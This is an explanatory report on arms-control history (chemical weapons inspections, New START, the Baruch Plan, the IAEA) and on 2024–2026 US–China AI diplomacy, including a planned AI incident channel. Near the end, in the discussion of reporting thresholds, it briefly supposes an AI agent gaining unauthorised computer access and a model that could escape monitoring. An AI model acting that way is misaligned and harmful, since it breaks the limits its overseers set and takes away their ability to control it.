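Chemical weapons production is hard to tell apart from civilian industry because nerve agents can be made from ingredients that also go into pesticides and plastics. Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague that visits private plants as well as military sites. Companies declare their production of listed chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors check the declarations. By July 2023, the member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

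Few military units handle chemical weapons, so an inspector at a chemical plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces. The greater worry was that inspections would expose trade secrets, and chemical companies successfully pressed for rules to protect them.

The convention also lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no member did so in the first 25 years. American law allows the president to refuse such an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. These are sensible precautions against spying, but they make hidden sites harder to find. Inspectors were much less successful at finding what states had hidden than at checking what they had declared. Syria, for example, joined in 2013, but the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin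 and chlorine in 2017.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty in the line that began with SALT. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) describes how the two sides exchanged data and inspected each other's nuclear bases until the Covid pandemic. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections never resumed after the pandemic, and President Putin formally halted them in 2023.

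The American officials CFR interviewed confirm that the inspections revealed more than whether each side was complying. Austin Long, formerly of the Pentagon, says they helped each country's intelligence services understand the structure of the other's forces. Both countries could accept this, probably because each had enough well-protected weapons to retaliate whatever the other learned. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, expects that without inspections, intelligence estimates will become vaguer and commanders will ask for more weapons as a precaution.

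Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year, though FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that American officials wanted a new agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons and addressing China's growing arsenal. Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Six months later, a source told Коммерсантъ that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

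On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for this dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, 2026), which would be a confidence-building measure rather than a limit on weapons.

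### What unequal strength does to a bargain

China has never signed an agreement limiting its long-range nuclear weapons. In February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first.

The numbers make this position easy to understand. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Even 1,000, which the Pentagon expects by 2030, would be only a quarter of what the United States or Russia has available for use, so each of those two must have around 4,000. Any simple formula for a three-way limit would be unacceptable to somebody:

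| Formula | Effect on China | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current numbers | Stays at about 15% of the American stockpile | Keeps its lead |
| The 1922 ratio of 5:3 | May build up to about 2,400 | Keeps 4,000, but loses most of its lead |
| Equal limit of 1,000 | May grow by more than half | Gives up three-quarters of its stockpile |

In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its tonnage to 60% of America's, although it had wanted 70%. The United States had a much larger economy and was building quickly, so Japan could expect to fall further behind without a treaty. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%. By the 1930s Japan's leaders no longer accepted a lower limit than America's, and they withdrew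 from the treaty.

The weaker side has good reason to accept an unequal limit if it expects the gap to widen. China has good reason to wait because it can expect the gap to narrow. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, cites a Pentagon estimate that China's nuclear stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020. A freeze in 2030 would leave China with about 25% of the American total instead of 15%, so each year of delay improves the terms it could get.

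Waiting also has drawbacks for the United States and Russia, because a limit that satisfied two rivals becomes harder to keep when a third is catching up. Long argues that the United States needs more deployed warheads because China's expansion gives it more targets to cover. Russia could then respond to the American increase.

China gave one hint of movement at Shenzhen. Xiaodon Liang notes in Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi's published statement did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. The same morning, however, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". If his account is accurate, China has put a number on its old condition, and negotiators at least have something to bargain over. The cut would leave the United States with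 about 2,000 usable warheads, more than three times as many as China has now.

### Where AI fits

Military AI falls in the theory's "dead zone" for arms control. Armed forces can adapt the same models that companies use, and evidence of a system's purpose is likely to be deep inside its code. Inspectors who examined that code might also learn about many other weapons and products. If the theory is right, governments would do better to restrict how states use AI than what AI they possess, although bans on use are hard to check in advance.

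A treaty on frontier AI could have a narrower target. With nuclear weapons, for example, Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing bomb material is much easier to check than a ban on turning that material into bombs, because production takes a few large plants, while the bombs can be made at any military base. The closest equivalent to those plants in AI is the large data centre.

| Feature | Battleship in 1922 | Large AI data centre | Finished AI model |
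|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Yes | Yes, but not what it is computing | No |
| Time to produce | Years | Months | Hours or less to copy |
| Military version recognisable | Yes | No | No |
| Used throughout the economy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets nearby | Dockyards and stocks | Companies' methods and customers' data | The model's design and weaknesses |

Data centres are large, as battleships were, but they can be built much faster. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A country that cheats might not need to build anything, since a company can switch its chips from serving customers to training a new model. In the formula above, λ would be high. G would also be high if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, but low if its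 rival could soon catch up.

The similarity between civilian and military AI matters less if a limit applies to both. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers of the 1920s could have made limits on their armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, both civilian and military. No government would have accepted that loss. A cap on the largest training runs would be far less drastic because countries could keep using their existing models, though they would give up any benefits the next generation might have brought.

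Secrecy is probably the hardest part. The chemical inspections show that private companies will admit inspectors if the rules protect their trade secrets. But inspectors learn little about an army from a chemical plant, while a data centre may hold military work, the weights of unreleased models and the records of thousands of customers. An AI agreement would need something like the sensor at the missile plant, which checked one thing and revealed nothing else. Coe and Vaynman also expect agreements to be easier between two open societies, and China is much less open than the United States.

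China is behind the United States in both AI and nuclear warheads, so it might see a freeze at current levels as a way to lock in the American lead. Washington would object that an equal cap gives up that lead by letting China catch up. But the gap in AI is a matter of months, so the United States would give up less by accepting an equal cap on AI than by accepting one on warheads.

Past treaties also suggest that a cap on compute would push the competition elsewhere. Limits on battleships shifted competition to cruisers, and limits on launchers shifted it to warheads. Finke expects AI to keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms, neither of which can be seen from a satellite.

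## Why did international control of atomic energy fail in 1946?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority owned or ran every dangerous atomic plant in the world. This went further than the later Cold War treaties, which left each government in charge of its own weapons and factories. The proposal is the closest precedent for placing a decisive technology under a supranational institution, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it.

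### Why inspection seemed inadequate

The plan began with five consultants to the State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal. One of them was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, so their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how they first looked for a way to make inspection work and unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work.

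The consultants' main technical objection to relying on inspection was that atomic power and atomic bombs need the same materials and much the same plants, so inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owners meant to do with its output. Guarding one large uranium enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own could miss a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants thought the political problem was worse, because as long as rival countries ran their own atomic industries, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

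They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the plants that could make bomb material and carry out any research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, because it would be a violation for anyone but the Authority to have a dangerous plant. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would notice and could seize the plants on theirs. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation in the negotiations that followed, called the scheme "an embryo of world government" (Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*).

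Two of the plan's technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is impossible. They also thought usable uranium was rare enough for one body to control. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that geologists had found far more of it by the 1950s. Even a successful agreement in 1946 would probably have needed rewriting within ten years.

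### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect them.

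His argument was that a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The Council would then have at most a year to respond, and could easily spend it arguing.

Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann replied that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it with or without the Council's approval, and the only real sanction was the threat of war. A majority vote would not have made war with the Soviet Union less dangerous. But the clause hurt the negotiations. The Soviet Union had joined the United Nations on condition that it got a veto, and on the 12-member commission it could count only on Poland as an ally.

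The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations. He left it to a committee to work out how to check compliance and to discuss sanctions, according to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening. In July he denied that he wanted only national enforcement and said the Security Council could impose sanctions (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

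### Who gives up what first?

The United States was bringing its troops home and relied on its atomic bombs to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret, because American bombers could not hit them without knowing where they were. Each country's plan for international control required the other to give up its main protection first.

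Under the American plan, the Authority would start with a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to admit foreigners. The United States would then hand over its know-how, its plants, its bomb material and finally its bombs. The table shows what each side would have had if the deal had collapsed partway through.

| Point of collapse | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
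| American plan, after the uranium survey | Its bombs and plants, and a better idea of where to aim | Some scientific information, but less secrecy |
| American plan, after the handover of plants but not bombs | Its bombs, and plants on its soil that it could seize | Perhaps plants on its soil, and a year's work to a first bomb |
| American plan, after completion | No bombs, but plants on its soil and people who had built bombs | Plants on its soil, but no experience of building bombs |
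| Soviet plan, after three months | No bombs, but the plants to make more | Its army, its secrecy and a bomb programme nobody had inspected |

The United States has the advantage in all three rows for its own plan. The consultants intended this. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would be "in a favorable position" on atomic weapons. It did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto.

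The Soviet plan was less one-sided than it looked, because the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and could have replaced them in a year or so. The draft treaty did not require it to close its plants. The plan's greater defect was that neither government would have known whether the other was building bombs in secret.

Some concessions are also harder to take back than others, because a country can rebuild a bomb it has destroyed but can't make a rival forget where a factory is. The Americans had a similar worry about know-how. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country a year on a five-year bomb programme. The consultants left the order of steps for diplomats to settle later, on the view that it would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan could work. They were right,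 but the two governments never agreed on an order.

### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

The two sides moved closer that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that in November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the veto over punishments was the only major point still in dispute, but that was probably too optimistic, since Gromyko was still asking for a separate treaty banning the bomb and the order of steps was still unsettled.

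Baruch forced a vote on his principles on 30 December 1946. Ten members of the commission voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote.

In June 1947 Gromyko made a more detailed offer. An international commission would have its own inspectors, with access to any atomic mine or plant and the right to investigate suspected violations. Countries would keep their own plants, and the Security Council would deal with offenders. The next day Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris that the offer was a new concession. But by then the Western experts had spent a year on the American plan and were convinced that atomic plants were too dangerous to leave under national control. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the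 UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, which surprised most American planners. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had predicted that the American monopoly would fade over five to twenty years, but it ended less than three and a half years after the report. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up quickly.

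A government that overestimates its lead has less reason to give it up in negotiations. Better intelligence might not have helped, though. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that solid evidence of Soviet progress could have set off a war. Several American generals and commentators wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and one military analyst proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan.

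### Could any version have worked?

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Oppenheimer called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Sincerity probably varied among the Americans involved and over time. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants believed in their plan, but conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for show. The Soviet government was doing much the same.

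Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials thought their bombs gave them diplomatic power and expected to stay ahead in any arms race. Better diplomacy would not have changed any of this. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in remote circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

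Goldschmidt is more hopeful, at least about 1947. He thinks a treaty like Gromyko's second offer could have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it, if every country had joined. The United States had so few bombs then that it could not have hidden a significant number. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000, and nobody could have verified that all of them had been destroyed.

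The best evidence against him is Gromyko's statement, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. The first remark suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but the second is also consistent with a trust game. Nobody can say which it was, because the United States never offered to stop making bombs first. Still, Stalin seems not to have feared the bomb or an arms race very much, and few American officials were looking more than ten years ahead. In terms of the models of AI races, both sides gave little weight to the harm a catastrophe would do.

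### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind. Their most encouraging finding is that international control, a radical idea, became official policy only ten months after Hiroshima. Even hard-headed officials supported it, though many only as long as it required no real sacrifice from the United States.

They warn that the comparison with AI is weak in several places. Companies lead AI development, and AI is harder to monitor than atomic energy. A country with enough protected bombs to retaliate gains little from building more, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. By 1946, people had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, while the dangers of advanced AI are still partly theoretical.

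The order of steps may be easier to agree on for AI than it was for atomic weapons. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so it and the Soviet Union had no first step they could take together. The United States and China both have advanced AI companies and could, for example, stop their largest training runs on the same day. China could still object, as the Soviet Union did, to opening its facilities while the United States kept an advantage. Once inspectors had seen those facilities, China could not take back what they had learned.

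### The agency that came instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing atomic technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own or run them. The United States helped to create the IAEA ten years after rejecting Gromyko's second offer, which had proposed a rather similar system.

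The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) most of its work. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, because they had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy peacefully, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though without a deadline.

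Each country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check these records with measurements, samples, seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go almost straight into a weapon, they usually aim to detect the loss within about a month.

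| The IAEA can | The IAEA cannot |
|---|---|
| Check declared material and plants | Own the material or run the plants |
| Visit other sites at short notice, in countries that have signed an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol | Force its way into any site |
| Ask for a special inspection if it suspects something is missing | Carry one out if the government refuses |
| Report a violation to the Security Council and suspend its own assistance | Impose sanctions or override a veto |
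| Inspect civilian plants that the five nuclear-weapon states offer | Inspect their weapons or make them disarm |

The agency has missed some cheating and failed to stop other cheating that it detected. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The Additional Protocol was created in response. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 showed that the government had not declared all its plutonium. The government refused a special inspection, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which allows withdrawal at three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty.

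The agency also lacks the technical lead that the 1946 consultants considered essential. Its inspectors learn to use their measuring instruments at Los Alamos, which belongs to the United States, one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that there was no prospect of security in a system that left atomic plants in national hands and relied on inspection. This was too pessimistic about most countries. Only nine have nuclear weapons today, although many of the others had their own reasons not to build them, such as American protection. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the great powers from the inspections it requires of everyone else, so it has never tested whether inspection could restrain the rivals the report was concerned with.

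## What have the two governments agreed about AI so far?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also describe a principle about military operations and a plan for "joint guardrails", but China's official accounts don't confirm either. Neither government has accepted inspectors in its AI laboratories or any limit on what those laboratories build.

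| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Technical talks, no agreement | "Constructive" exchange of views, no agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same |
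| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations; "joint guardrails" | An action plan for relations in general; a call by Xi for human control of AI |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, but say the subject was military AI. The US would not trade chips for safety commitments, and there was no second round.

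The presidents got further than their officials. In Lima that November they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' accounts of the meeting include the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country's policy depended on the other's. Diplomats had negotiated only when and where to announce it. Each government would presumably keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever the other did, because a machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner too. The statement can therefore hold without verification, but it is weak evidence that the two could agree on anything either was tempted to break.

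### Beijing and Washington

Interest in official talks revived in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Singer notes that, since the Geneva talks, Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's.

During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue between the governments, but did not say that this was its purpose. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes that Bessent's emphasis on terrorists and criminals moved the subject away from military competition between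 the two states, which made it easier for both to accept.

The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that Washington advertised deals afterward, while Beijing advertised a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American wording was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same as in the Chinese text.

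Trade negotiators prepared the September agreement. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. They talked about sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called at the White House for AI to remain under human control (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both).

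The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. These commitments are the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its term for AI in general, and reported that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term, but Xinhua still used "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

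### What did Xi agree to in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

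The Chinese texts only partly support Bessent. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents the remark as his own view. In this account, the two sides agree only to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it has no military clause either. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, which goes slightly further than the Chinese text, where each leader calls for it separately.

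Xi had already used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July (quoted in Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), and he used them again at the White House in September. They are compatible with a promise about military AI, but they don't show that he made one.

Beijing's omission is not strong evidence against Bessent, though. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that the Chinese account also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his government preferred not to publish. But it would be harder to hold China to a promise that only an American official has described than to the nuclear principle, which both governments put in writing in 2024.

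It is also unclear whether the new dialogue has held a working session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The published accounts of Shenzhen describe no separate meeting of officials or experts, and there was no public sign of one by early December. Korea JoongAng Daily had taken the promised November exchange to mean the presidents' meeting, which would have been an unlikely place to compare testing methods.

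Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In November neither government gave a date for the action plan or the guardrails, so neither has publicly committed to having them ready by the summit.

### What counts as human involvement?

Bessent described the military agreement in ways that would amount to different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation, so the attack satisfies the last version but may well break the first. A warship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles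 could also break the first version, although one such shot is not a major operation.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The amount of participation matters because a person can approve a decision without controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries, which would leave less time for human judgment.

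Governments have discussed these definitions at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. They produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but no treaty. The current group of experts was supposed to finish its proposals before the convention's review conference in November 2026.

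The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted in favour and China abstained. In 2025 the United States, Russia and a handful of other countries voted against a further resolution on the subject, but China did not.

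China has sounded more favourable to a ban than the United States, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that a ban would cover very little. In 2018 it supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. It defined them as weapons that, among other things, killed indiscriminately and could not be stopped once started, which hardly any army would want. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot. Under their own definitions, both governments could probably keep Bessent's promise without changing any weapon they plan to build.

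### The hotline and the rules for ships

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline, set up in 1963, was actually a teleprinter link. It let the leaders exchange written messages much faster than during the Cuban missile crisis the year before, when messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to transmit and translate.

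The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading to the scene were going to investigate, not to join the war. Neither leader was obliged to send messages or tell the truth, but Johnson had good reason to do both.

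The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 went further by setting rules of conduct. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing one another for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships two days in a row. The agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance and each side to give notice of dangerous exercises. It also barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

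| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function | Messages between leaders | Rules for ships and aircraft | Messages about AI incidents |
| When it applies | When either leader chooses | When the two navies meet at sea | Not defined |
| Who handles it | Leaders and their staff | The two navies | Not announced |
| Limits on weapons | None | None | None |

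Both Cold War agreements were meant to prevent a war by mistake, not to change the military balance, so neither limited weapons. The AI channel currently resembles the hotline more than the 1972 agreement because it has no rules of conduct. But a president using the AI channel may know less about a runaway AI agent than the company that built it does, whereas Johnson, using the hotline, knew where his aircraft were going and why. A quick reply that turned out to be wrong could make matters worse.

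Both sides also have to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned memorandum between the two militaries could help, but only if they follow it when relations are bad.

### What would make the channel work?

Paul Triolo of DGA told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the job, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutions.

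The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to agree on. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. A company might also discover during internal testing that its model could escape monitoring. If it contained the model in time, neither threshold would require a report, although the other country might need that warning most.

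Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would distinguish accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems. But officials may have to send a first message before they know whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the systems best but only governments can manage a crisis. She proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis mechanism from there.

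Reporting an incident can also reveal a weakness. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials see the dialogue as a source of valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and may decide to reveal as little as possible. This is a milder version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections. A short report could reduce the problem by giving the time, the affected network and the steps under way, without explaining how the model did the damage.

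### A ceiling or a first step?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two governments can agree on for now. He argues that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. In the long run he wants more, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's.

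They would rather keep such bargains out of the dialogue for now. They favour a "parallel" approach, taken from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government adopts the precautions it considers sensible and shares what it has learned, without making its own safety work depend on concessions. Red lines might follow once there is more trust. Xiao and Sisson also see modest steps as a foundation for larger ones. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University is less hopeful, and thinks Xi wants the talks to continue for their own sake.

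History gives only limited support to the idea that small agreements build the confidence needed for arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement less than seven weeks before the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and their Incidents at Sea agreement one day before SALT I. One day is too short for the first agreement to have built the confidence needed for the second, and better relations probably made both possible. The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, but no arms limits followed.

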